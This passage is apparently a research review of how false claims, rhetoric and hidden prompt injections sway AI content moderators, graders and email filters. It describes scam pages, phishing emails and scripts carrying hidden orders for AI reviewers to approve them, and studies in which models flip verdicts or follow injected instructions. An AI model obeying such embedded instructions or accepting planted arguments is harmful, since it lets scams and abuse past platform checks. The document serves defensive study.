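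Part of the commercial models' overconfidence may come from the prompt's instruction not to answer "underdetermined" merely because some information could theoretically be missing. When Lu and colleagues also gave the models the atomic rules and their relations, scores rose by at most 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.8. Prompts meant to guide the models' reasoning changed scores by −4.4 to +2.2 points. Those prompts added only brief advice to check conditions separately and consider how they interact, so they are a weak test of what longer reasoning could do.

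In the fourth task, the prompt supplied the missing audience and purpose. Several open models mostly ignored a legitimate purpose. InternVL3.5-8B correctly judged 99.5% of the versions that broke the rules but only 22.4% of those the rules allowed. Stating a purpose, true or false, would probably have little effect on a model like that. The three commercial models were more balanced, correctly allowing about 60% of permitted versions but also allowing 29% to 36% of forbidden ones.

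Because the supplied purpose was always true, the task rewards a model for changing its verdict when it reads about a legitimate purpose. A dishonest author wants the same response, and a model that accepted every false caption could still get a perfect score.

No case in RuleSafe-VL came from an adversary, so its scores do not measure how often false claims succeed. Its labels would not reliably identify false claims either. An annotator could mark a justification rule as satisfied if the post contained an explicit sign of purpose, and a well-written false caption would look like one. The benchmark shows that early-2026 models often failed to detect when a fact was missing. Newer models may be better at detecting this, but they would still need evidence from outside the post to determine whether an unsupported claim was true.

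### Detailed rules, looser enforcement

Even a carefully written exception limits an adversary only if the model applies it as written. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) draws on the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A *rule* fixes in advance which facts lead to which result, as a 50 mph speed limit does, while a *standard*, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it.

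Facebook's hate-speech policy has become much more rule-like, gaining definitions, examples and specific exceptions as it grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 at the end of 2024. Meta has since cut it to roughly 1,300. Keydar and colleagues argue that LLM moderators nevertheless enforce such rules more like standards, because they weigh many features of the context at once. They call this "rules by the millions" because a model has learned a vast number of small patterns and combines them in ways that nobody can easily inspect.

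The researchers illustrate this with a small test of Google's Gemini, using an antisemitic claim about who owns American media. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech when it had no attribution. It changed its verdict to not hate speech when the researchers attributed the claim to the New York Times, and back to hate speech when they attributed it to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The definition of hate speech in the prompt had no exception for newspapers or for reporting. Gemini apparently gave weight to the source anyway, though the only evidence that the newspaper had made the claim was the sentence itself.

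Three sentences and a one-line definition suggest why looser enforcement could leave more room for argument, but they cannot show how a model would apply a detailed policy. A model that kept strictly to the listed exceptions could reject a respectable source as irrelevant, while one that weighs everything might be swayed by a source, a tone or an appeal to fairness that the policy doesn't mention.

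Stricter enforcement would not remove the problem, because an adversary can learn what to claim from the published exceptions. A moderator applying a standard can at least be suspicious of a caption that meets every formal condition but does not fit the rest of the post. Looser enforcement probably increases the number of arguments that might work, while strict enforcement makes the successful ones easier to predict. Keydar and colleagues did not test false claims under both approaches, so it is unclear how much the difference matters in practice.

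## Are people already doing this to working systems?

People are already trying. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the company's threat research team, Unit 42, describes text the scammer hid in the page's code for an AI ad reviewer to find. The scammer presented the text as new system instructions, told the reviewer to approve the ad, and claimed that a compliance team had already validated it.

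The order to approve is an embedded instruction, and the claim about the compliance team is an embedded argument. Using both makes sense because a reviewer that ignores instructions in an ad might still accept the claim that someone at the platform has cleared it.

Unit 42 counted 24 attempts on the page, some of which the scammer had labelled in the code as layers. Some used text that was too small to see or the same colour as the background. Others repeated the order in several languages or used a script to assemble the text after the page had loaded. The scammer probably didn't know how the reviewer would read the page, so tried many methods. The text was hidden from customers but readable by software, which is the reverse of how sellers disguise banned claims.

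Unit 42 describes the case in a heading as the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad checker. It rates the attack as high severity based on what attackers want to achieve, because it has little information about which techniques succeed. The page is good evidence that someone thought AI ad reviewers were worth attacking, but no evidence that a reviewer obeyed the hidden text or even read it.

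### Hidden instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common such text is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion URLs from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. They also used two search engines that index servers connected to the internet. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The crawl supplied 9,676 of those pages, or about eight per million URLs searched.

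About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments in the code, metadata and the headers that a server sends with the page. Most of the injections had nothing to do with moderation. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, for example by demanding random numbers instead of an answer. Roughly 4,100 were meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,100 to make bots reveal themselves, and about 1,500 to improve how AI systems would describe or rank something. Khodayari and colleagues identified five kinds of target, none of them moderators: data scrapers, search engines, customer-support bots, hiring tools and agents that carry out tasks.

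Only 220 of the 12,075 injections in the crawl came from users interacting with a site, for example by commenting on a blog or forum. Another 2,124 were in material that third parties placed on a platform, such as job postings. The rest came from the people running the sites, who have no moderator to persuade on their own pages.

In 99% of cases, the person who wrote the injection tried to replace the model's task, and Khodayari and colleagues conclude that attackers prefer this to subtle persuasion. But their search used a list of phrases and could hardly have found anything else. Someone who falsely claims that a product has a licence, or that a video is educational, wouldn't need any of those phrases, so the number of embedded arguments on the same pages remains unknown.

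The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials. The researchers then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
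| Structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text followed the instruction most often, 8.0% of the time. The closed commercial models, including GPT-5.4, followed it in only 5 of 800 trials across all four forms. In six trials, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

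Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between the forms to the clues around the hidden text. In the HTML, a model can detect that an instruction is in a comment or styled to be invisible, and either is a reason to distrust it. Converting the page to plain text removes these clues, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

Some of the improvement is less reassuring because HTML and full server responses were often too long for a model to take in, so it failed before it could obey anything. These failures probably don't account for the whole difference. Even if the failed HTML trials had complied at the highest rate in the experiment, 8%, the total for HTML would have risen only to about 2.7%, still below the 3.9% for plain text. Snapshots rarely failed and had the same low compliance as HTML, which also suggests that failures weren't the only cause. But a snapshot shows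 the page as displayed, so it may have left out some of the hidden text.

These rates are only a rough guide for moderation. A demand for random numbers is obviously unrelated to summarising a page, which is a reason for a model to ignore it. An injected order to approve fits a moderator's task better, since approval is one of its normal answers. The experiment also tested very few arguments, and it used text from the web unchanged, without trying to find more effective wording.

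In April 2026, two companies reported similar searches. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google's researchers searched several monthly versions of the same public web archive for well-known prompt-injection phrases. They had the company's Gemini model classify the matches, then checked the results by hand. Many matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to steer AI summaries, search-engine promotion and efforts to keep AI systems away. A small number were malicious, aiming to steal data or delete files, and most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count for it, so the increase could represent very few pages.

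Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten live sites found by the security company Forcepoint. One contained complete steps for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. On another, the author told AI systems not to answer questions about the page, saying the copyright owner had forbidden it, so the text is both an instruction and an argument. Sewani points out that the same approach could silence a moderation system, and lists systems that review ads or moderate pages among those at risk. Neither company showed a victim's system obeying any of this text.

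Not every retelling kept the distinction between attempts and successes. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) cited the two companies as saying that attackers were now executing such attacks "against production AI systems". Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* was closer to the original reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

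### What spammers do to email filters

Email filtering resembles moderation more closely than web browsing does. Both filters and moderators judge content whose author wants a particular verdict, and spammers have been trying to get past filters for decades.

Spammers seem to have started targeting language models fairly recently. In 2024, the security company Kaspersky searched the open web, its email database and its collection of scam pages for familiar injection phrases. Its research site, Securelist, reported that the search found job applicants trying to influence hiring software and people protesting against AI, but no spam emails or scam pages that used prompt injection for malicious purposes. In August 2025, Red Hot Cyber (2025) described a fake warning about an expiring Gmail password, with hidden prompt-style text meant to confuse the AI systems that security teams use to sort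 threats.

SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email sent the following month with a fake Booking.com invoice and an attachment that exploited a known flaw in Windows. In hidden text, the sender told any language model reading the email to classify it as benign, arguing that it was a routine notice from a business partner and posed little risk. The sender probably added irrelevant comments in several languages to confuse filters that try to detect a message's language. StrongestLayer, the security vendor that found the email, called the campaign an attempt to get past AI scanners but gave no example of one that had been fooled.

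Direct orders of this kind appear to be rare. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email security company Sublime, wrote that such orders made up less than 1% of what they saw. Far more often, the sender hid harmless text in a malicious email and gave the filter no order. In one fake warning about cloud storage, the sender hid the small print of a real Adidas newsletter. A message about health insurance contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background.

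Bertiger and Wescott also call this prompt injection, but it is closer to disguise. The novel makes the email as a whole look less like phishing, without giving the filter a reason to accept a health insurance offer. The difference affects how to read the industry's numbers, because a company that counts both disguise and instructions as prompt injection will report many more attacks on AI systems than one that counts only instructions.

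Sublime's filter caught both messages. When IT Brew asked Wescott whether the tactic had worked anywhere, he said, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview.

Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a stranger example that Sublime found later. The sender of a phishing email included text made to look like data from the recipient's web browser, followed by first-person sentences written as if an AI assistant were describing its own rules. Scholten and Filar think the sender wanted the filter to mistake this text for its own instructions or thoughts. That would make it an embedded instruction, although it contains no direct order. They also suggest other uses for the fake browser data, such as identifying the phishing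 kit that produced the email. Sublime's system flagged these messages as malicious too.

The largest published count comes from another vendor. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April that promised gift cards or reward points and contained hidden stories, conversations or project notes. Generative AI makes disguise on this scale easy, since every email can have different filler. Barracuda detected these emails, but an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents lists them as successes under the title *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* ("text salting" is the trade's name for hidden filler). Barracuda did not report how many emails its filter missed or how many reached people who used other filters.

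Hiding text can also work against the sender. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which draws on more than a year of email data, found hidden content far more often in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate messages. A filter that detects hidden text can therefore treat it as a warning sign, regardless of its content.

Security researchers had shown that some invisible characters can carry messages that language models can read but people cannot see, a technique made famous by attacks on AI, so Microsoft began looking for those characters in email. On 9 February 2026, matches jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. The messages Microsoft's researchers examined contained none of the hidden instructions to AI assistants that they had expected. The senders, who were offering fake business loans, had inserted the characters into words such as "funding" so that filters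 would not recognise the words.

Microsoft said that defences that did not depend on catching the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages. On the busiest day, when the campaign sent 2.37 million messages, those defences could still have missed as many as 24,000.

All of these companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have reason to make the threat look serious and to report that their own products stopped it. Their accounts are good evidence that the messages exist, because they show the text or describe it in detail, but much weaker evidence of how often filters fail.

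### What platforms have reported

Social networks, marketplaces and app stores are the hardest places to survey from outside. Google's archive leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google says people have found prompt injections on social media, but it has left them for a separate study. The most detailed platform report comes from Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its network and uses language models to check it for abuse.

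Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes customers who tried to influence those checks. In March 2026, during a surge in scripts that used Cloudflare's service to disguise internet traffic, the company's security team found one with thousands of lines of comments addressed to AI. The comments did nothing when the script ran. Their author wrote them in many languages to persuade a working automated reviewer that the code was safe. Cloudflare caught this script but did not say whether similar ones had passed.

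In a test, one team added false safety claims to 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive and showed them to seven models. The most vulnerable model flagged 90% of the scripts without the claims and 67% when a modest number of claims were added. When the team repeated the claims a thousand times, most models became more likely to flag the scripts, and one of them flagged 91%.

Cloudflare also reports that average detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when the claims made up a very small part of the file, and concludes that subtle claims work best. This comparison is less convincing because some of the drop may come from file size. Added comments almost inevitably make up a tiny share of a large file, and the models caught only 12% to 18% of the largest files whether or not they contained false claims. Cloudflare itself considers sheer volume a bigger problem than deceptive language.

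The loan scammers used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service that moderates what its customers send. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the invisible characters and that its moderation gave the same verdicts with and without them. This is the right way to test whether a trick changes a verdict, though identical verdicts can both be wrong. The scammers continued sending large numbers of these messages, mostly through ActiveCampaign, for about three months.

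### Why successes are hard to see from outside

Suppose the company selling plant-extract capsules falsely claims in an ad that they are a licensed medicine, and the ad appears. An outsider can't tell why it was approved. A fixed classifier may have scored it so low that it never reached a language model. The language model may have missed the cure claim, or a human reviewer may have made the decision. Moderation systems can miss many violations anyway, as Bluesky's older pipeline did, so a prohibited post still being up is very weak evidence that an argument in it worked.

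Showing that the argument changed the verdict would require giving the same moderator the ad with and without the licence claim, under the same policy, and repeating the test because a model's verdict can vary. Normally only the platform can do this. It may never run the test, since an approved ad generates no error message, and if it finds a weakness, publishing the details would show other advertisers what to write. An advertiser who has found an argument that works has even less reason to publish it.

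Security companies mainly count what their products detect, so their totals omit attacks that leave no trace in their systems. Scammers can also avoid public surveys by showing one version of a page to a particular AI system and a harmless version to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues say their data would not reveal this practice.

User complaints provide some of the missing evidence, and *EvoHarmBench* drew its posts from them. But a complaint identifies the post without explaining why the moderator allowed it.

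False claims of purpose are probably the hardest to count, because they can appear in ordinary captions that a search for hidden text or suspicious phrases would miss. Alibaba's *Yuvion VL* confirms that people use such claims against production systems but does not establish how often the claims succeed.

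## How far do arguments move the verdict, and does more reasoning help?

In a laboratory, researchers can show a model the capsule ad with and without the false licence claim, a comparison that outsiders cannot make on a platform. The usual result of this *paired test* is the flip rate, the share of rejected ads that the model approves once the claim is added. If a model rejects 80 of 100 banned ads without the claim and approves 20 of those 80 with it, the flip rate is 25%. In the simplest version, the argument is part of the item and the model reads it once. An author who can reply to a rejection gets more chances to change the verdict.

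A flip rate can mislead in two ways. It includes verdicts that would have changed between runs anyway, so a careful test also counts the changes when researchers repeat the plain item or add text with no argument in it. A low flip rate also may not be a good sign. A moderator that ignored every licence claim and one that checked every claim against the register of medicines would both have a flip rate of zero. To tell them apart, researchers need to include honest claims that should change the verdict, a control that many studies lack. If the ads are for medicines that really are licensed, the moderator that checks the register approves them, while the one that ignores claims still rejects them.

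Cai and colleagues come close to including this control. Their models judged both correct and wrong answers about images, and explanations made them more likely to accept either kind. With a plain explanation, the models rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of correct answers, down from 23.3%. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so it barely reflected the large increase in wrong answers accepted.

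Signal detection theory separates two changes that could produce this pattern. The models may have become worse at telling right from wrong, or they may have become readier to accept anything. Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers that a model rejects, $R_c$ the share of correct answers it rejects, and $z$ the function that turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve:

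$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\right]$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means greater readiness to accept. With the averages above, $d'$ rises from about 0.54 to 0.61, while $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each model and also found a clear shift towards acceptance but no clear change in discrimination. If moderators behave like this, supplying a plausible argument makes acceptance more likely, whether or not the argument is true.

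A model accepted 36% to 39% of even the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" when they came with a plausible explanation. It accepted 10% when they came with empty text instead, so the content of the explanation seems to account for the reversal of a little over a quarter of these confident rejections.

### Rhetoric in a mathematics exam

*Can You Trick the Grader?*, from August 2025, tests arguments that should never change a verdict. The researchers took up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors, which people then checked. Fourteen models graded each solution from 0 to 5, with and without added text using one of seven techniques:

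- consistency, an appeal to the grader's own earlier judgments
- majority, a claim that most people agree with the solution
- flattery
- reciprocity, a suggestion that the writer's effort deserves a fair return
- pity
- authority, a claim that an expert has approved the solution
- identity, an appeal to the grader's role as a lover of logic and accuracy

The paper reports that rhetoric raised a benchmark's mean score for wrong solutions by up to 8%. The largest rise came from GPT-3.5, which gave wrong solutions to a set of 40 competition problems an average of 3.88 without rhetoric and 4.19 with appeals to consistency.

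Consistency had the strongest effect overall. Across four of the models, it raised the mean score in 22 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 3.55% where it worked. Reciprocity worked in 23 combinations but raised scores less, by 2.34%. Pity worked in only seven. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was more susceptible than the 8-billion version, as was GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o mini.

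Those averages leave out the cases where rhetoric backfired, as it usually did on GPT-4o. 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark lowered its scores, and the mean change overall was about −0.7%. Claims of majority agreement lowered its scores on every benchmark, by as much as 6.5%. An attacker who knew which technique to choose could still benefit, because appeals to consistency and reciprocity mostly worked on GPT-4o too.

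Combining techniques raised scores further. On Qwen 2.5 14B, consistency alone raised scores by 1.6% to 3.4%, depending on the benchmark. Adding an appeal to the grader's identity brought the increase to between 5.8% and 10.6%.

These shifts are small on a five-point scale, and a platform's verdict changes only if a score crosses a threshold. The models were also poor graders, since GPT-3.5 scored wrong solutions at about 4 out of 5 before anyone tried to persuade it. All 14 models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. The larger problem is that moderation differs from grading mathematics. An honest claim about who wrote something or why can rightly change a moderation verdict, but it can't justify a better mathematics grade because it has no bearing on whether the calculation is right.

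### How persuadable should a judge be?

Courts face a version of this problem, because a judge has to be open to good arguments to give the parties a hearing, but also has to decide the case rather than always side with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured where language models fall between never being persuaded and always siding with the better advocate.

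Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They reasoned that a dissent shows competent lawyers can reach either answer. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. The 20 AI judges were ten models or close relatives, each run with more and with less thinking. For each decision, an AI judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

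With no agreed right answer, there are no errors to count. Suttle and Lillis instead measured how much the outcome depended on who was arguing. If two advocates meet $n$ times before the same judge and win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of those cases, the judge's persuadability is

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

The advocates argued sides chosen at random, so a judge unaffected by their skill should split its decisions evenly between them and score 0. A judge that favours one advocate 75% of the time scores 0.25, and one that always favours the same advocate scores 0.5.

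Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, meaning the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, beat GPT-4o, the weakest, 63% of the time before the least affected judge and over 90% of the time before the most affected.

Some of this advantage came from better legal points. Suttle and Lillis had two models argue against copies of themselves, giving one copy of each a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. As judges, Qwen models also favoured the side that made more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

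The comparison with people is less clear. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and picked the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, and about 90 would be expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, as the model judges consistently did. The models were apparently responding to features that the graduates did not value. But the graduates agreed so little that their choices are weak evidence that the models were wrong.

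A model with a low persuadability score can still be easy to sway. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one of the lowest scores when it used minimal reasoning, but swapping the order of the two arguments changed its decision in 58% of trials. When Suttle and Lillis showed it a single argument against its original decision, it switched sides 82% of the time. Its score was low because it was poor at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so the better advocate gained little. A platform that tested its moderator only with competing arguments could mistake this weakness for independence.

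The single-argument test is closer to ordinary moderation, in which a post may contain the author's case without a reply. The moderator can weigh the platform's policy against that case, but the policy was written before the post, so it can't include a rebuttal of the particular claim.

### A test that the sender can pass

If a moderator relies heavily on a sign that an author can supply, the author may not need to persuade it. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, studied this in email. Eleven models decided whether to block 2,000 synthetic messages, half of them phishing, under ten versions of the operator's standing instructions. Some versions gave the model general guidance on how cautious to be, while others told it to focus on whether the sender's web domain matched the links' domain.

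Narrowing the instructions to this sign cut Claude Haiku 4.5's recall to 75.4%, from an average of 94.6% under six general prompts. Litvak attributes this loss, the largest in the study, to the model replacing its broader reasoning with one check. But the narrow prompt also cut the share of legitimate emails Haiku blocked from 81% to about 3%, so most operators would prefer it. Some weaker detectors improved on both measures. GPT-4o mini's recall rose from 32.8% to 93.7%, while its false alarm rate fell from 15.1% to 3.8%.

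The low false-alarm rates are partly due to the test set. The sender's domain matched the links in 98.4% of its legitimate emails, a much higher share than in real correspondence. GPT-4o mini blocked 72 of 100 extra legitimate emails in which the domains differed, as they do when a colleague shares a document on another company's service.

Litvak then considered a sender who knows about the check. For about $10, a phisher can register a domain and use it for both the sender's address and the link. On 73 emails with matching domains, the models' average recall under the narrow instructions was 43.1%, against 84.6% for other phishing. Under minimal instructions that did not mention domains, they caught 81.2% of the same emails, so the narrow instructions made them less likely to recognise attacks they could otherwise catch.

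The models' explanations fit this account. In Litvak's keyword search of 281 longer explanations for letting such emails through, 98% cited the consistent domains as evidence of legitimacy. About a tenth mentioned something suspicious but dismissed it. Grok 4.1, for example, called part of a web address "unusual" but wrote that this "does not override domain consistency". The difference in recall between the two sets of instructions also fits this account.

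A matching domain works like a licence claim in the capsule ad, even though it isn't an argument, because the author controls it and it meets the condition the moderator has been told to look for.

### Does thinking longer protect the moderator?

Litvak left out models that reason at length, because they are too slow and expensive for sorting email. There is good reason to expect them to do better, since a model that works through a post step by step has more chances to notice that a claim has no support or that the caption doesn't fit the picture. But it may also have more chances to accept the author's premise and reason carefully from it, as the models did with the matching domains.

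The best evidence that reasoning protects models from persuasion comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?* They asked models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, kept those that a model answered correctly, and asked again with a message from another model arguing for a wrong option. The flip rate is the share of answers that switched to that option. In models with a thinking mode that users can turn on or off, turning it on lowered the flip rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the message gave only the persuader's finished argument, and by 10.4 points when it also included the reasoning that the persuader had written beforehand. For models without a thinking mode, an instruction to reason step by step helped only slightly.

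The same experiments give reason to doubt that models judge arguments mainly by their logic. In one comparison, the persuader succeeded 46.3% of the time without its written reasoning and 65.8% with it. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length worked almost as well, at 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion worked better, at 70.9%. Content still mattered, because substituting another model's reasoning about the same question lowered the success rate to 32.4%.

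This conflicts with other evidence on empty text. Such text made the image judges of Cai and colleagues slightly stricter, and in Cloudflare's test of malicious scripts, repeating a false safety claim a thousand times made most models more suspicious. The results may differ partly because Zhao and colleagues padded a message that already argued for an answer, whereas the empty explanations replaced the argument. The type of task could also matter, since a long comment in a computer program is more suspicious than a long answer to an exam question.

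Thinking had less consistent effects in the legal experiment. Suttle and Lillis first had each judge decide cases from the facts alone, then gave it the facts again with one argument for the opposite side. The table shows how often each judge changed its decision.

| Judge | Less or no thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 17% |
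| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 44% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 76% | 74% |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 75% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82% | 70% |

More thinking went with fewer reversals in six of the ten pairs and more reversals in four. It lowered the reversal rate for all three large commercial models, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. The rate varied far more between models, from 7% for one judge to 93% for another. Some of the reversals are noise, particularly for the smaller models. Magistral gave its most common answer only 71% of the time even without an argument. Because these were hard cases, a reversal may sometimes have been reasonable.

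Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted well in the image experiment, where explanations slightly increased its rejection of wrong answers, from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%. This doesn't necessarily show that it can recognize bad arguments, because Gemini 3.1 was also the commercial model that most often treated underdetermined moderation cases as decidable. A model that is overconfident in its first reading may reject valid corrections as well as misleading arguments. GPT-5.6 Luna also resisted on the main set of images, but it became more accepting on a separate set that tested whether models could locate objects.

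Asking for reasoning in the prompt has had mixed results. *Can You Trick the Grader?* found that asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the effect of rhetoric, because the persuasive language carried over into the model's justification. That test covered only one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on one benchmark. Cai and colleagues had their judges reason before giving a verdict and found that explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers. The judges did better when they first answered the question themselves, which gave them something to compare the argument with. This raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% compared with explanations alone.

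### Reasoning without an adversary

A moderator that resists arguments can still be bad at moderation, so it also matters how reasoning affects verdicts on ordinary content. Wu, Lu and Mou (2026) argue in *CARO* that reasoning models tend to follow "decision shortcuts", which are features of a text that suggest the wrong verdict. One example is a friendly remark that every Indian person the writer knows dances when they hear music. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 classified it as discriminatory because it generalised about a group.

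On Chinese moderation data with many ambiguous posts, two reasoning models scored lower on average than general models from the same companies. DeepSeek R1 had an average F1 of 77.1, against 80.3 for DeepSeek V3, and QwQ-32B had 69.1, against 74.3 for Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ did much better than Qwen2.5 on political content (75.4 against 59.1) but much worse on pornography (69.6 against 91.1). These shortcuts occurred naturally, so the results do not show how either kind of model responds when an author plants one deliberately.

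Wu and colleagues trained a small model to reason by analogy, as experienced moderators do when they recall similar cases. For each training example, they retrieved similar labelled posts and had R1 write reasoning that compared them with the example. They trained the model on this reasoning, then rewarded it for making explicit comparisons. Its F1 rose from 64.3 to 89.2. Training on the labels alone reached 84.2, so most of the gain did not depend on analogies. Training on conventional step-by-step reasoning reached only 80.0, so it helped this model less than training on the labels alone.

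*CHAIRO* (2026) describes the opposite mistake from R1's. A model reasoning step by step checked a statement that equated low scores with low ability for insults, incitement and attacks on particular groups, found none, and passed it as safe.

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, adds some support for the view that thinking can hurt. In one task, models had to find every violation in posts that often broke several rules at once. With thinking turned on, DeepSeek-v3.1's Macro-F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.47 and GLM-4.5's from 0.58 to 0.52, and DeepSeek took about seven times as long. Dong and colleagues conclude that reasoning can be counterproductive when a model has to follow rules strictly. The other task changed the rules to suit the setting, for instance by permitting most insults in a live chat about computer games. Thinking raised DeepSeek's F1 there from 0.60 to 0.65,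 while GLM's fell from 0.57 to 0.55.

These losses complicate comparisons of flip rates. Suppose a moderator catches 80 of 100 violations when it answers without thinking, and an argument reverses 20 of those verdicts. With thinking, it catches 65 and the argument reverses 10. The flip rate falls from 25% to about 15%, but the moderator now catches 55 violations that carry the argument instead of 60. A platform would need to know both the flip rate and the share of violations caught without the argument, and the persuasion experiments rarely report anything like the latter for moderation.

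### What the model can check for itself

Reasoning may help mainly when a model has its own grounds for an answer, which would help explain much of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of thinking using factual questions that the model had already answered correctly. They also found that models gave way more easily on questions of opinion. The legal cases had no settled answer, and one-sided arguments swayed most of the smaller judge models.

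Cai and colleagues allow a more direct comparison because they also made a set of easy questions, which the models answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly. Persuasive explanations lowered the models' rejection of wrong answers on this set from 84% to 77%. On the main set, where the models' own accuracy averaged 52.1%, the drop was 12.5 points. Knowing the answer appears to have reduced the effect of persuasion but not eliminated it, though the two sets also differed in other ways.

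The type of argument may also matter. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much persuasion changed models' moral judgments when their reasoning was more or less stable. Susceptibility to false but reasoned claims about consequences differed by a factor of two between the groups, while the ratios for appeals to authority and emotion were only 1.05 and 1.21. Better reasoning might therefore help a moderator resist a bad interpretation of a rule but do little against a claim that staff have already approved an ad.

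Models cannot work out some of the facts that decide moderation cases. Litvak tried more careful instructions, which told models to consider whether the domain was well established and the message plausible, even when the domains matched. The instructions helped on many emails but often caused more false alarms. On ten phishing emails that had already got past three models under these instructions, GPT-4o mini let nine through again. It described one attacker's domain as "established", although it had no record of when the domain was registered or who owned it.

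## What changes when the adversary can answer back or try again?

Suppose the moderator rejects the ad for plant-extract capsules despite its false licence claim. The advertiser can appeal and argue that the rejection was a mistake, or reword the ad and submit it again. A rival can report one of the company's honest ads and give reasons for removing it. Where people check a model's verdicts, a dishonest or careless reviewer can leave a note telling the model it was wrong. In each case the moderator has to consider a new text after reaching a verdict, and the writer may know the verdict and the reason for it.

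### Appeals and reports that give reasons

During the war in Gaza, Meta's systems removed a post with footage of a strike, then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier's score, with no human review. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) gives this as an example of what can go wrong without human oversight. Such an appeal is hard to win by argument, because a fixed classifier cannot take into account what the user writes.

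Meta has also made it easier for users to argue. Its *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes a feature, launched on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November, that lets people claim a policy exception when they appeal. The Oversight Board reports that Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate-speech removals in February 2024, and that eight in ten of the people appealing added context. One in three of those chose "it was a joke" and one in five said they meant to raise awareness. That comes to nearly two million claims of humour and over a million of raising awareness. Many were probably true, but a dishonest user could choose the same options without having read the policy.

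A language model may now read an appeal, since such models have taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes a couple in Portugal who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused them of fraud, rejected their appeal a week later in what Constantin calls an automated decision, and told them they could not request another review. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts reporters asked about. That reply doesn't establish whether a person made the final decision on each appeal, as Meta says happens when it disables an account.

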